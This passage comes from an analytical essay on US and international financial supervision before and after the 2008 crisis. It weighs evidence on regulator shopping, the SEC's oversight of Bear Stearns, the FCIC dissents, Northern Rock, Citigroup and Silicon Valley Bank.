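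The OCC argued that a bank operating across the country should not have to follow dozens of different lending laws. It added its own rule against making loans mainly on the value of the home, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. It also said that national banks had made only a small share of subprime loans. Critics replied that the OCC had blocked states that were trying to stop bad lending, partly to win business. In 2002, the Comptroller of the Currency, John Hawke, had described freedom from state law as an advantage of the national charter. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC took national charters in 2004, although JPMorgan was also merging with a bank that already had one.

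The override is a natural experiment because it changed the law for national banks only in states that had passed strict lending laws. Economists can compare national banks with other lenders in those states, then check whether the same difference appeared in states without such laws. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that national banks in the affected states began making more loans with prepayment penalties. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors responded by making more loans that postponed repayment, so the override seems to have affected lenders it did not cover.

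In a related paper, Di Maggio and Kermani estimated that, in states with strict laws, annual lending rose about 11 percent in the counties with the most national banks relative to those with the fewest. House prices and local employment also grew faster in the counties with the most national banks, and later fell back. Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White found that default risk on some types of loan increased among the lenders that the override had freed from state law.

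These studies provide better evidence of harm than the story of Countrywide, because the change came early enough to affect loans made during the boom. But they measure the effect of removing a rule, and do not show that national banks' examiners had become more lenient or that most of the banks had chosen their charters to escape state law. The override also cannot explain the many bad loans made by independent mortgage companies, which the states still regulated.

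The Dodd-Frank Act ended the exemption for banks' subsidiaries and made it harder to override state consumer laws. How far those laws apply to the banks themselves is still disputed. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to examine how much a particular state law interferes with a national bank's powers, but it set no clear threshold.

### Choices of supervisor in 2025 and 2026

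American banks can still choose between a national and a state charter, and a state bank can still choose whether to join the Federal Reserve System. The Dodd-Frank Act made it harder to make the move Colonial tried in 2008. A bank under a formal enforcement order, or an informal agreement about a significant problem, generally cannot change charters unless its old and new supervisors accept a plan to deal with the problem. The restriction does less to stop a bank that switches before its supervisor has acted.

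Some companies can also choose a structure that keeps the parent outside Federal Reserve supervision. The owner of an industrial bank, a kind of state-chartered lender found mainly in Utah, does not become a bank holding company, and generally neither does the owner of a national trust bank without insured deposits. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved trust banks of this type for several cryptocurrency firms, including Ripple and Paxos. Firms have good commercial reasons to want such a charter, since it replaces a collection of state licences with one federal supervisor. Countrywide also said it wanted one supervisor.

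In July 2025, Congress created another choice of supervisor with the GENIUS Act, this time for issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. An issuer with no more than $10 billion of tokens outstanding can choose state supervision if federal officials certify that the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. Larger issuers must generally move to federal supervision or stop issuing new tokens until they are back under the limit. Certification may prevent states from using weaker written rules to attract issuers. It will be harder to prevent differences in how strictly examiners apply the rules, which is the kind of difference Agarwal and colleagues found between state and federal bank supervisors.

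## What happened when the securities regulator took on whole investment banks?

The SEC had no authority over the parent companies of the five largest American investment banks until they volunteered for supervision. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all owned securities brokers, which the SEC had long regulated. In 2004 the SEC offered to let these brokers calculate their capital in a more favourable way if their parents accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. All five agreed. The arrangement, called the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, lasted four years, and by the end of it none of the five was still an independent investment bank.

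### What the firms gave and received

The SEC's commissioners approved the programme unanimously, according to a press report quoted in the blog post *SEC: Brokerage Collapse Was Our Fault* (2008). The fullest account of how it worked is *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a review by the SEC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, requested by Senator Charles Grassley.

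The firms' main reward was an exemption from part of the net capital rule, which requires a broker to hold enough liquid assets to pay its customers and other claimants promptly. Under the standard rule, a broker subtracts a fixed percentage of the value of its own investments from its capital, in case their prices fall. Suppose a broker owns $100 million of shares and must subtract $15 million. If the SEC instead lets it use a statistical model that produces a deduction of $9 million, the broker can count an extra $6 million towards its minimum capital while owning the same shares. This Modern World, another blog, cites testimony from 2000 in which Henry Paulson, then head of Goldman Sachs, said that his firm and others had urged the SEC for years to change the rule. The firms also wanted an American supervisor that European governments would accept.

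In return, each parent agreed to keep a documented system for controlling risk, report its capital and liquidity, and open its books and those of its unlicensed subsidiaries to the SEC. A parent could later withdraw. Congress had given the SEC no power to impose these terms, so the agency used its power over brokers' capital to obtain the parents' consent.

Other agencies already supervised parts of these groups. Lehman, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley owned thrifts, so the OTS also supervised their parent companies. Those three and Goldman Sachs also owned industrial banks in Utah, which the state and the FDIC examined. Bear Stearns owned no thrift, so the SEC was its parent's only consolidated supervisor, and confusion between the SEC and the OTS cannot explain its collapse.

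About 25 people ran the programme in early 2008. About 13 of them monitored the firms, in teams of three per firm, mostly through regular meetings with managers. Another seven were responsible for inspecting the firms' controls, and their office had no head. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, moved responsibility for inspections to this group in March 2007, but it completed none in the next eighteen months.

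The SEC had also admitted four of the five firms before finishing the inspections that were supposed to show whether they were ready. SEC staff agreed that Bear Stearns had to resolve a problem with its internal audit records before it could join. The SEC approved the firm's application in November 2005 anyway, and staff never checked its later assurance that it had fixed the problem.

### The tests Bear Stearns passed

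Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and the most dependent on mortgages. By its own figures, which the inspector general did not recalculate, it met the programme's capital and liquidity standards throughout, including the week it collapsed.

| Test | Standard | Bear Stearns's result | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the whole group | 10 percent of risk-weighted assets | Above the standard | The group's total borrowing |
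| Capital of the broker, before deductions for risk | At least $1 billion, with a warning to the SEC below $5 billion | Above the minimum | Debts of the parent and its other subsidiaries |
| Pool of cash and easily sold securities | $5 billion ($10 billion at the other four firms) | $7.6 billion in May 2007, $21 billion in early March 2008 | How much lenders could withdraw in a few days |
| Plan for a funding crisis | Survive a year without new unsecured loans | Met | Loss of loans backed by securities |

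The group's assets were about 33 times its equity, so equity was only about 3 percent of assets. The group still passed the capital test because the test weighted assets by risk. If the average weight were 30 percent, $100 of assets would count as $30, and $3 of capital would be 10 percent of that. A fall of just over 3 percent in the value of the assets would still wipe out the equity.

The liquidity plan had a different weakness. It assumed that lenders might stop making unsecured loans to the firm but would keep lending against good securities. From November 2006, Bear Stearns replaced much of its unsecured borrowing with secured loans, which were cheaper and which most people in the industry thought were more reliable. The change also made the SEC's test easier to pass, because the firm now relied more on the kind of lending that the test assumed would continue.

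Bear Stearns's own planning for a run on secured loans was more realistic than the SEC's test. Its 60-day cash forecast counted existing credit lines but did not assume that secured lending would always be available, and the firm tried to get lenders to commit in advance. The inspector general concluded that the crisis had not been "totally unanticipated" by Bear Stearns.

### The collapse in March 2008

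Two Bear Stearns hedge funds failed in June 2007 after losses on subprime mortgages. The SEC then checked the firm's capital and liquidity daily, and the firm raised its liquidity sharply. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that Bear Stearns had ended 2007 with $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities, and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Its $21 billion liquidity pool was well above the SEC's $5 billion standard but much smaller than the amount that lenders could refuse to renew the next morning.

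In the week of 10 March, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash. Hedge funds moved their money elsewhere, and lenders refused to renew loans even when the collateral was worth more than the loan and had been issued by government-backed agencies. On Friday 14 March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency money through JPMorgan Chase, because Bear Stearns, unlike a bank, could not borrow from it directly. JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm that Sunday, with further support from the Federal Reserve. Shareholders eventually received $10 a share, compared with a price of $158 the previous April.

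Cox told Congress that Bear Stearns was well capitalised and had suffered a crisis of confidence. The inspector general thought the firm's capital might have been part of the problem, and pointed to a ten-year bond it had recently issued at an interest rate 3.62 percentage points above Treasury bonds. By March, investors wanted 4.60 points. They evidently doubted that the firm had enough capital, whatever the official ratio showed. More capital would have given lenders less reason to leave, but it is hard to say how much the firm would have needed once lenders were refusing good collateral.

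### What the inspector general found

The review appeared on 25 September 2008. Its most damaging finding was that staff in the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the programme, had noticed many of the risks and done little about them. The review did not claim to show that weak supervision had caused the collapse.

Before Bear Stearns joined, the division knew that the firm's mortgage holdings had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded the firm's own limits, but it made no effort to get the firm to reduce them. It also knew that the firm had too few people checking its mortgage models, and that these people sat at the same desks as the traders and at times lacked expertise in mortgages. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the inspector general, concluded that the review of those models was unfinished when the firm collapsed.

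In 2005 the division saw a list of mortgage-market shocks that Bear Stearns proposed to test. Kyle found no evidence that the firm had run these tests before 2007. He also found that in 2006, while looking into trouble at one of the firm's subsidiaries, the division had identified the kinds of risk that later developed into the subprime crisis. The division did not press Bear Stearns to plan for a collapse of the subprime market or to hold fewer subprime loans. It also never asked the board or the chief executive of any of the five firms how much risk they were willing to take.

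Some of the failures were between offices within the SEC. When Cox moved responsibility for inspections, the office that lost it stopped following up its earlier findings, while the division that took over assumed the other office was still handling them. A separate division reviewed the firms' public accounts without knowing what information the supervisors had. It took more than seven months to ask Bear Stearns about its subprime holdings as of November 2006, then repeatedly extended the firm's deadline to reply. It finished reviewing the answer on 2 April 2008, more than two weeks after the sale to JPMorgan. These offices all had the same chairman, so having a single agency evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will combine what its offices know.

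The Division of Trading and Markets accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it but called the review "fundamentally flawed". It complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff and had treated their informal notes as settled conclusions. The inspector general replied that his auditors had talked to the division's managers weekly, and sometimes daily, during five months of fieldwork. He also said the division had left two sets of written questions unanswered.

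The division's better argument was that the weakness of its tests was clear only in hindsight. It had applied the same international capital standard that banks used, added a liquidity requirement that the standard lacked, and set both at levels it considered conservative. No regulator's model at the time allowed for lenders refusing good collateral. That is a fair defence of the tests, but it does not explain why staff failed to object when they saw mortgage holdings above the firm's own limits.

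The division explained that it was responsible for checking that Bear Stearns measured and controlled its exposures, and that it did not think it should dictate the firm's business strategy. It added that the firm had responded to staff concerns about its models with plans to improve them. But when a firm has put so much of its money into mortgages, its strategy is the main risk, and a supervisor that will not challenge that strategy can do little more than ask the firm to measure the risk better.

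### Did the 2004 rule raise leverage from 12 to 1 to over 30 to 1?

The best-known criticism of the programme is that it let the five firms raise their leverage from 12:1 to 30:1 or even 40:1. This Modern World repeats this claim from a New York Times article. Lee Pickard, a former head of the SEC division responsible for brokers, gave the claim authority in August 2008 when he blamed the losses at Bear Stearns and other large brokers on inadequate capital and a lack of limits on debt.

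The net capital rule applied to the broker and never limited how much the parent could borrow, whereas the figures above 30 to 1 compare the entire group's assets with its equity. GAO's *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009) explains that the rule exists to protect others in the market from a broker's failure and to let a failing broker close in an orderly way.

Suppose a group has $100 billion of assets, with $40 billion in its broker and $60 billion in other subsidiaries. The parent has $3 billion of equity. It borrows $1 billion and puts all $4 billion into the broker as equity. The other subsidiaries are funded entirely by debt. The broker's leverage is 10 to 1, while the group's is 33 to 1. Even a strict 12-to-1 limit on the broker would have allowed this.

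The old rule did not impose such a limit on these brokers. It offered two ways to set a broker's minimum capital. The basic method capped certain debts at 15 times net capital and required the broker to warn the SEC at 12 times. Since 1975, brokers could instead hold net capital equal to 2 percent of an amount based mainly on what their customers owed them. A broker with $10 billion of these customer debts would need $200 million. The division noted in its reply to the inspector general that all five firms' brokers used the second method, as did most other large brokers. The deductions for risky investments restrained their borrowing instead, so the 2004 change affected them through those deductions.

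The history of the firms' leverage does not support the claim either. Investment banks were already borrowing far more than 12 times their equity in the late 1990s, when the old rule was in force. GAO cites studies that found leverage rose steadily across the financial sector before the crisis, including at firms the 2004 rule did not apply to. The inspector general's chart of the five firms' leverage begins in August 2006, too late to show what changed in 2004.

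A weaker criticism is still valid, because smaller deductions let a broker support more investments with the same capital. The division said it had required extra fixed deductions on top of the models' results, which would have reduced this effect. Nobody has shown that the effect explains the groups' borrowing. The SEC also asked a lot of the firms in 2004 but did not ask them to limit total leverage, though American banks already had such a limit.

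The division defended this omission too. A leverage ratio treats a Treasury bond and an emerging-market share as equally risky, largely misses derivatives, and encourages firms to move assets off their balance sheets, as banks had done with their conduits. But a leverage limit, though crude, would not have depended on Bear Stearns's models, which the SEC had reason to distrust.

### Was voluntary supervision the problem?

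After Bear Stearns collapsed, the SEC collected more information about the other investment banks' funding, began testing how they would cope with losing secured loans, and invited examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to join its reviews. In July 2008 it signed an agreement to share information with the Federal Reserve. Both agencies were therefore watching Lehman Brothers more closely in the months before its bankruptcy. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, later reported that SEC staff had known Lehman was exceeding its own risk limits and had left that decision to its managers.

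Cox ended the programme on 26 September because, he said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), "voluntary regulation does not work". Firms could leave whenever they wished, which he thought weakened the supervisors' sense of their own authority. By then the SEC had no firms left to supervise under the programme, because JPMorgan owned Bear Stearns, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

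Cox's explanation has some support from inside the agency. The division told the inspector general that a firm's right to leave created tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose tougher requirements. But it also insisted that it always had broad authority to make a parent raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. The SEC could have threatened to withdraw the broker's exemption, and a firm that left would have risked its standing in Europe. The inspector general found no sign that the division had formally or informally pressed Bear Stearns to raise more equity before March 2008, so the firm never had to decide whether to refuse.

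Staff may have held back because they expected a refusal. But the SEC was also lax where it had compulsory powers. Large brokers had to file regular reports about the risks in their affiliated companies. A companion review by the inspector general found that nearly a third of the 146 brokers covered had failed to file, and that staff examined only six brokers' reports in depth.

The SEC had no legal authority to supervise a whole group that chose not to join the programme. For the five that joined, the larger problem was that the programme's published goal included protecting "the broader financial system", but none of the criteria for judging its success covered the effect of a firm's failure on that system. Its rules did better by the SEC's traditional standard, which was protecting customers. They treated money held in a regulated subsidiary as unavailable to rescue the parent, and Bear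 Stearns's two brokers still had adequate capital in the week the group collapsed.

The SEC also could not lend to the firms, and a mandate to supervise them would not have changed that. A bank supervisor could assume that a sound bank short of cash would get help from the Federal Reserve. The SEC applied the banks' capital standard to firms that had no such assurance, and its liquidity rules were supposed to make up the difference. Without the power to lend, the SEC had more reason to act early on Bear Stearns's mortgages. Its staff had seen enough by 2006 to try, but the agency failed to act.

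## Was the division among regulators to blame?

The ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission disagreed about what had caused the crisis. The six Democratic appointees signed the main report in January 2011. Three of the four Republican appointees wrote a joint dissent, and the fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote his own. None of the three documents blames the crisis chiefly on the number of regulatory agencies. The strongest argument for that view would draw mostly on the majority's findings.

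### The case against divided supervision

The majority argued that deregulation had opened gaps in the oversight of shadow banking and privately traded derivatives, where trillions of dollars were at risk. The government had let firms pick their supervisors. The OCC and the OTS, caught up in disputes over jurisdiction, had overridden state laws against abusive lending. When the panic came, officials did not know how firms were connected. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives contracts had created.

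These findings form a plausible story. Risky business moves to where the rules are weakest, and supervisors who might object either lack jurisdiction or worry about losing the firm to a rival agency. Because no agency adds up the exposures, officials believe that risk is spread out when it is concentrated in a few large firms. By the time they learn otherwise, they can do little except commit public money, as when the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to AIG.

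But the majority also rejected the idea that regulators had lacked the power to protect the system. It wrote that they had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it", citing the SEC's handling of the investment banks and the New York Fed's handling of Citigroup. It added that where regulators did lack authority, they could have asked for it. The majority never said whether the gaps or the failures to use existing power mattered more, so a reader could conclude from its report that either was the main problem.

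### Two dissents

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, complained that the majority had listed everything that went wrong without working out what mattered. Their own list of ten causes does not include divided supervision. It covers cheap money from abroad, a credit bubble, bad mortgages, inflated credit ratings, and firms that bet on housing with too little capital and too much overnight borrowing.

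The dissenters argued mainly by comparison. House prices also soared in Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia. Banks failed or needed rescue in ten European countries, some of which had stricter supervision than the United States. American commercial banks got into trouble alongside the lightly supervised investment banks. Their example was Wachovia, which suffered a run in 2008 although the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC all supervised it.

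The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Some European banks, especially German ones, lost money on American mortgage securities, so their troubles may have been partly a result of American supervision rather than an independent test of it. Wachovia is also a weak example, because many of its worst loans came from Golden West, a thrift group supervised by the OTS, which Wachovia bought in 2006. The argument is stronger for Ireland and Spain, where regulated local banks lent too much against local property.

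The dissenters also distinguished two ways that many firms can fail together. In contagion, one firm's collapse inflicts losses on the firms it owes. In a common shock, firms that have no dealings with one another fail at the same time because they made the same bet. The dissenters thought both had happened in 2008. Divided supervision is still a concern in a common shock, because an agency looking at one firm cannot see the danger. An examiner who finds $50 billion of mortgage securities at a bank may reasonably expect the bank to be able to sell them, but would think differently on learning that a dozen other firms held similar securities and would have to sell in the same month.

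Hennessey and colleagues accepted that non-bank mortgage lenders had flourished under ineffective state regulation, and that poor supervision was partly responsible for what happened at Countrywide and AIG. But they objected to treating these failures of supervision as the main explanation for the crisis.

In *Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011) thought American housing policy was the essential cause of the crisis. Since 1992, he argued, the government had pushed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other lenders to relax their standards so that more people could own homes. By his count, this led to 27 million subprime or otherwise risky loans, half of all American mortgages. Other countries also had housing bubbles, some larger, but he said their losses were small because their loans were better.

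The evidence for Wallison's view is weaker than the evidence for the joint dissent. The majority found that loans Fannie and Freddie had bought or guaranteed were far less likely to become seriously delinquent than other securitized loans to borrowers with similar credit scores. The three other Republican appointees also thought housing policy could not explain the crisis by itself. Ireland had needed an international bailout two months before Wallison published, largely because of its banks' losses on property loans, though much of that lending had gone to developers rather than homeowners.

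Wallison's remarks on supervision are more convincing. He pointed out that banks and thrifts failed even though a 1991 law had subjected them to the strictest bank regulation since the 1930s. He also noted that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of its credit default swaps, which makes it risky to generalise from AIG to the whole swaps market.

### Three different claims

Blaming the division among regulators can mean that gaps existed, that the gaps made losses larger, or that closing them would have prevented the crisis. Nobody on the commission disputed that gaps existed. There is decent evidence that they made losses larger in some places. AIG's swaps are one example, and the studies of the OCC's override of state lending laws found riskier lending where the override applied. No one has a good estimate of how much the gaps added to total losses.

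The claim about prevention is much more ambitious, because it holds only if a supervisor with full authority and full information would have recognised the danger and acted on it. Nobody can test that directly, but a few supervisors had nearly that much authority and information.

### Northern Rock and Britain's single regulator

In Britain, one body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), regulated banks, insurers and securities markets. In September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times. The bank had funded its rapid growth by borrowing heavily in wholesale money markets, where lending had all but stopped in August.

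The Select Committee on Treasury's *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, put most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors. It also concluded that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had systematically failed in its duty to make sure the bank would not threaten the wider system. The FSA largely agreed. Its internal auditors found that supervisors had not pressed the bank about the weakness of its business model, that their managers had not checked their work properly, and that the agency had assigned too few people to the bank and had not made full use of the information it had.

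According to *The blame game* (Moore, 2008), a newspaper account of the audit, supervisors held eight of their regular meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, none of them in 2005. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were telephone calls. Northern Rock was also the only firm in the FSA's "high impact" category without a programme for reducing its risks.

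Britain had put banking and insurance supervisors under one chief executive, but a bank could still be supervised by people who mostly knew insurance. Until June 2006, Northern Rock's supervisors belonged to a department that mainly dealt with insurance companies. The job then passed to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group, and Northern Rock was supervised alongside other deposit-taking banks only from February 2007. Within the SEC, too, offices had trouble sharing what they knew about Bear Stearns.

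The FSA's board cautioned that better supervision might not have changed the outcome. The board had an interest in saying so, but the claim is hard to refute. The auditors described Northern Rock as an extreme case among the firms they reviewed. But RBS and HBOS, much larger banks that the FSA also supervised, needed government capital a year later.

The FSA shared responsibility for financial stability with the Treasury and the Bank of England, so Britain was not a pure case of unified supervision. The Select Committee on Treasury found that this arrangement had no clear leadership. It thought that the three authorities and Northern Rock should have arranged and announced emergency support within hours of the decision to provide it, but they took days. Dividing responsibility therefore did harm once the emergency had begun, but it cannot explain why the FSA had missed the risk in earlier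 years.

### Citigroup

The Federal Reserve supervised Citigroup, the parent company, and the OCC supervised its national bank, Citibank. These were the American agencies with the most experience of large banks, yet Citigroup received more federal help than any other bank in the crisis. *Citigroup* (2014), a law review case study, reports more than $130 billion of write-downs between mid-2007 and the end of 2009, $45 billion of new federal capital, and $500 billion of guarantees and other assistance.

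Two kinds of mortgage exposure caused much of the early damage. Citigroup had kept the top, "super-senior" layers of the CDOs it created. It had also written liquidity puts, which were promises to buy the commercial paper that some CDOs issued if other investors stopped buying it. On 15 October 2007 Citigroup told the public it had $13 billion of subprime exposure, but it gave its board a figure of $55 billion. The FCIC (2010) later asked Robert Rubin, a former chairman of Citigroup, to explain the discrepancy. Nearly all of it came from $16 billion of super-senior CDOs and $27 billion of liquidity puts and similar promises.

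Supervisors had looked at this kind of business before. In late 2005 an OCC examiner joined a two-week Federal Reserve review of structured credit trading in London. In *Citibank London Correlation Book*, Vourvoulias (2005) rated price risk as high and warned that a change in market liquidity or an error in the models could do considerable damage. The London book was separate from the super-senior CDOs, but the warning would have applied to both. The OCC had also reviewed the liquidity puts in 2003 to check Citigroup's accounting, but it did not examine what they might cost the bank.

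The Federal Reserve had shown that it could restrain Citigroup when it chose to. In 2005, after a series of compliance scandals, it told the company to make no more large acquisitions, and it lifted this restriction in 2006. In February 2008, after Citigroup had reported enormous losses, the OCC wrote to the company about two examinations, one of the CDOs and liquidity puts and the other of the board's oversight of risk (OCC, 2008). For the second, examiners reviewed problems that they had told the company to fix during the previous three years.

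Citigroup is an imperfect test because its supervision was divided too. The OCC (2010) listed the SEC as supervisor of the group's American securities broker, the FSA as supervisor of a British one, and the OTS as supervisor of a thrift until late 2006. Citibank, which the OCC supervised, held 49.5 percent of the group's assets that year. But the Federal Reserve was responsible for the whole group, and Citibank had written the liquidity puts. Neither agency needed a new law to ask how much the puts could cost.

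### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia divided supervision differently. In Canada, one federal agency supervised the soundness of banks and many insurers, while the provinces regulated securities markets. Since 1998, Australia had used one agency to keep banks and insurers sound and another to police how firms treated customers and investors. No large bank in either country failed or needed government capital in 2008, though both governments helped their banks keep borrowing.

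One explanation is that each country had a supervisor whose main job was soundness and whose staff took that job seriously. VoxEU's *Should Europe reconsider its supervisory governance* cites a paper that credits Canada's supervisory culture, and notes that the agency's formal independence was not especially strong. John Palmer, who co-wrote the paper, had run the Canadian agency in the 1990s, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

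Several things other than the structure of their regulators could explain why Canadian and Australian banks fared better. Canadian banks had a limit on total leverage, kept most of the mortgages they made, and had to insure loans with small down payments. Lev Ratnovski and Rocco Huang of the International Monetary Fund compared 72 large banks and found that the Canadian ones stood out less for their capital than for their heavy reliance on deposits. Australia's four big banks earned good profits at home and had little reason to buy American mortgage securities. Australia was also selling iron ore and coal to China, and its government responded to the crisis with a large stimulus. House prices did not collapse in either country, so their supervisors never had to deal with the kind of housing crash that American supervisors failed to handle.

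Both countries also had failures under the same structures. The Australian insurer HIH collapsed in 2001, and a royal commission criticised the new soundness agency for reacting too slowly. The agency became more demanding afterwards, though the basic division of work stayed the same. In Canada, about C$32 billion of commercial paper issued by non-bank conduits froze in August 2007. Federal bank supervisors and provincial securities regulators had each left much of that market alone. Canada therefore had a gap much like the American one, and investors lost money because of it, but the country did not have a banking crisis.

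On this evidence, closing the gaps would probably not have prevented the American crisis, but it might have made it considerably smaller, especially if someone had limited AIG's swaps before 2006. The comparisons don't rule out that a very good unified supervisor would have done better, but they give little reason to expect a unified supervisor to be that good.

### The argument for overlapping supervisors

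Some economists think supervision can be too concentrated. A VoxEU column argues for two agencies, one to watch individual firms and another to watch the financial system. It draws on a 1999 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort in which a firm tries to persuade its supervisor to hide bad news. A single supervisor with all the information can promise silence. If two supervisors each know only part of it, neither can promise that the news will stay hidden, which makes collusion harder. The drawback is that firms must report twice and the agencies must coordinate.

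A second supervisor might also catch an honest mistake. Suppose each of two agencies has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous position. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. Suppose instead that in 20 percent of cases both agencies are misled by the same thing, such as a AAA rating, and that each has a 12.5 percent chance of missing the position in the rest. Each agency still misses 30 percent overall, but the chance that both do is about 21 percent. Relying on the same ratings and models can therefore remove most of the benefit of having a second agency.

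International comparisons help only a little. Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), in *The economic crisis*, studied 102 countries and found that those with more consolidated supervision were less resilient in 2008 and 2009. But countries whose supervisors were more independent and accountable, which the study treats as better governance, also did worse, and it is hard to see why accountability would deepen a recession. Todesco, in *Financial Supervision and Central Banking*, a university summary of an earlier version of the study, reports the same pattern for countries with more deregulated finance. Countries with large, open financial sectors were probably both more exposed to the crisis and quicker to modernise their supervision. The study does not show that merging agencies caused harm, but it does not support the view that merging them would have been a safeguard either.

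Eichengreen and Dincer (2011), in *Who Should Supervise?*, found fewer bad loans in countries where an independent agency outside the central bank supervised the banks. They studied which body supervises, so their results offer little evidence on whether two supervisors would do better than one.

The American cases show that overlap needs a second regulator that can examine banks without the first one's permission, is willing to use its powers, and forms its own judgment. At Washington Mutual, the FDIC grew worried before the OTS did, but it needed the OTS's permission to look closely and hesitated to use its own powers. The federal examiners who took turns with state examiners were stricter, and the banks could not refuse them entry. The four federal agencies that wrote the conduit rule worked together and all made the same mistake, so having more agencies did not bring in more opinions.

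Overlap can therefore be worthwhile when the second supervisor forms its own view, has its own access to the firm, and can act without the first one's consent. Federal regulators removed some protection of this kind when they overrode state lending laws, since several states had spotted abusive mortgages early.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

Apart from abolishing the OTS, the Dodd-Frank Act left most of the agencies in place. Its larger changes were to their powers and duties.

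| Problem | What the Act changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | Gave the CFTC and the SEC power over most swaps; allowed a new council to put a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision; created a consumer agency with power over non-bank mortgage lenders | The council must justify each choice of company, and companies can sue |
| Mismatched mandate | Told the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for the largest groups in order to protect financial stability; removed many limits on its examination of their subsidiaries | The SEC and state insurance departments kept their older purposes |
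| Divided view | Created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of the agencies meet under the Treasury secretary, and a research office to collect data for it | The council can make recommendations to its members but generally cannot give them orders |
| Regulator shopping | Moved the OTS's thrifts to other agencies; restricted changes of charter by troubled banks | Banks can still choose between state and national charters |
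| Failure to act | Required regular stress tests of large banks, so that examiners would have to ask about severe losses | Supervisors still decide how hard to press a bank that passes |

The power over non-bank companies addressed the problem of AIG most directly, but the council has used it only briefly. It designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife between 2013 and 2014. MetLife won a court case against its designation in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. Some of those three had shrunk or sold businesses in the meantime, so the releases were not simply a retreat. The power still exists, but it protects the financial system only if the council is willing to use it.

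### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had a clear supervisor in the Federal Reserve, which oversaw both the bank and its parent company, alongside California's banking department. The danger was inside the insured bank and didn't involve exotic contracts. Technology companies had deposited so much money that the group's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. The bank put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

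On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed it that morning.

Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Six of them came from a November 2021 examination that criticised the bank's planning for a loss of funding, yet supervisors continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. The bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017, but examiners did not issue a finding about this until November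 2022. Supervisory staff had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement but had not delivered it when the bank collapsed.

Like the hundreds of findings at Washington Mutual, the 31 findings mix serious problems with procedural ones, so the total should be treated with caution. The long list may even have distracted examiners from the two problems that mattered, uninsured deposits and falling bond prices. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, partly in response to this criticism.

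Barr also blamed weaker rules. A 2018 law had narrowed parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, and the Federal Reserve then relaxed its requirements for banks of this size. The review estimated that in December 2022 Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets required under the earlier liquidity rule. Barr thought a change in supervisory policy had made examiners less assertive, too. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that a review under one board member was too narrow a basis for such conclusions and called for an independent one. The argument about culture relies heavily on staff interviews, but the delays are documented.

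Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed in the same spring. Their federal supervisor was the FDIC, which also admitted that it should have acted sooner at Signature. Two agencies had examined different banks and underestimated the same risk, that uninsured depositors would all withdraw their money at once.

### Gap or failure to act

The table assigns each case to the problem that best explains it. Several of these judgements are close, and the number of rows in each category does not measure its share of the damage. The table includes Northern Rock, Citigroup and Silicon Valley Bank because their supervisors had clear authority, so these cases were always likely to be classed as failures to act.

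| Case | Main problem | Reason | Also involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private swaps market | Missing authority | Congress had excluded most of it from regulation in 2000 | None |
| Money market funds | Mismatched mandate | The SEC protected the funds' shareholders, who were safest if the funds stopped lending | None |
| AIG Financial Products | Mismatched mandate | The OTS could examine it, but the law directed the agency's attention to the thrift | A failure to act on what examiners saw in 2007 |
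| AIG's securities lending | Divided view | Several states were partly responsible, and nobody added the programme to the swaps | A slow response by the states |
| Countrywide | Regulator shopping | It appears to have wanted a gentler supervisor, though it had already made most of its worst loans | Weak supervision before the move |
| American banks' conduits | Failure to act | Federal agencies set the capital rule and understood how the guarantees could go wrong | Missing authority over foreign and non-bank sponsors |
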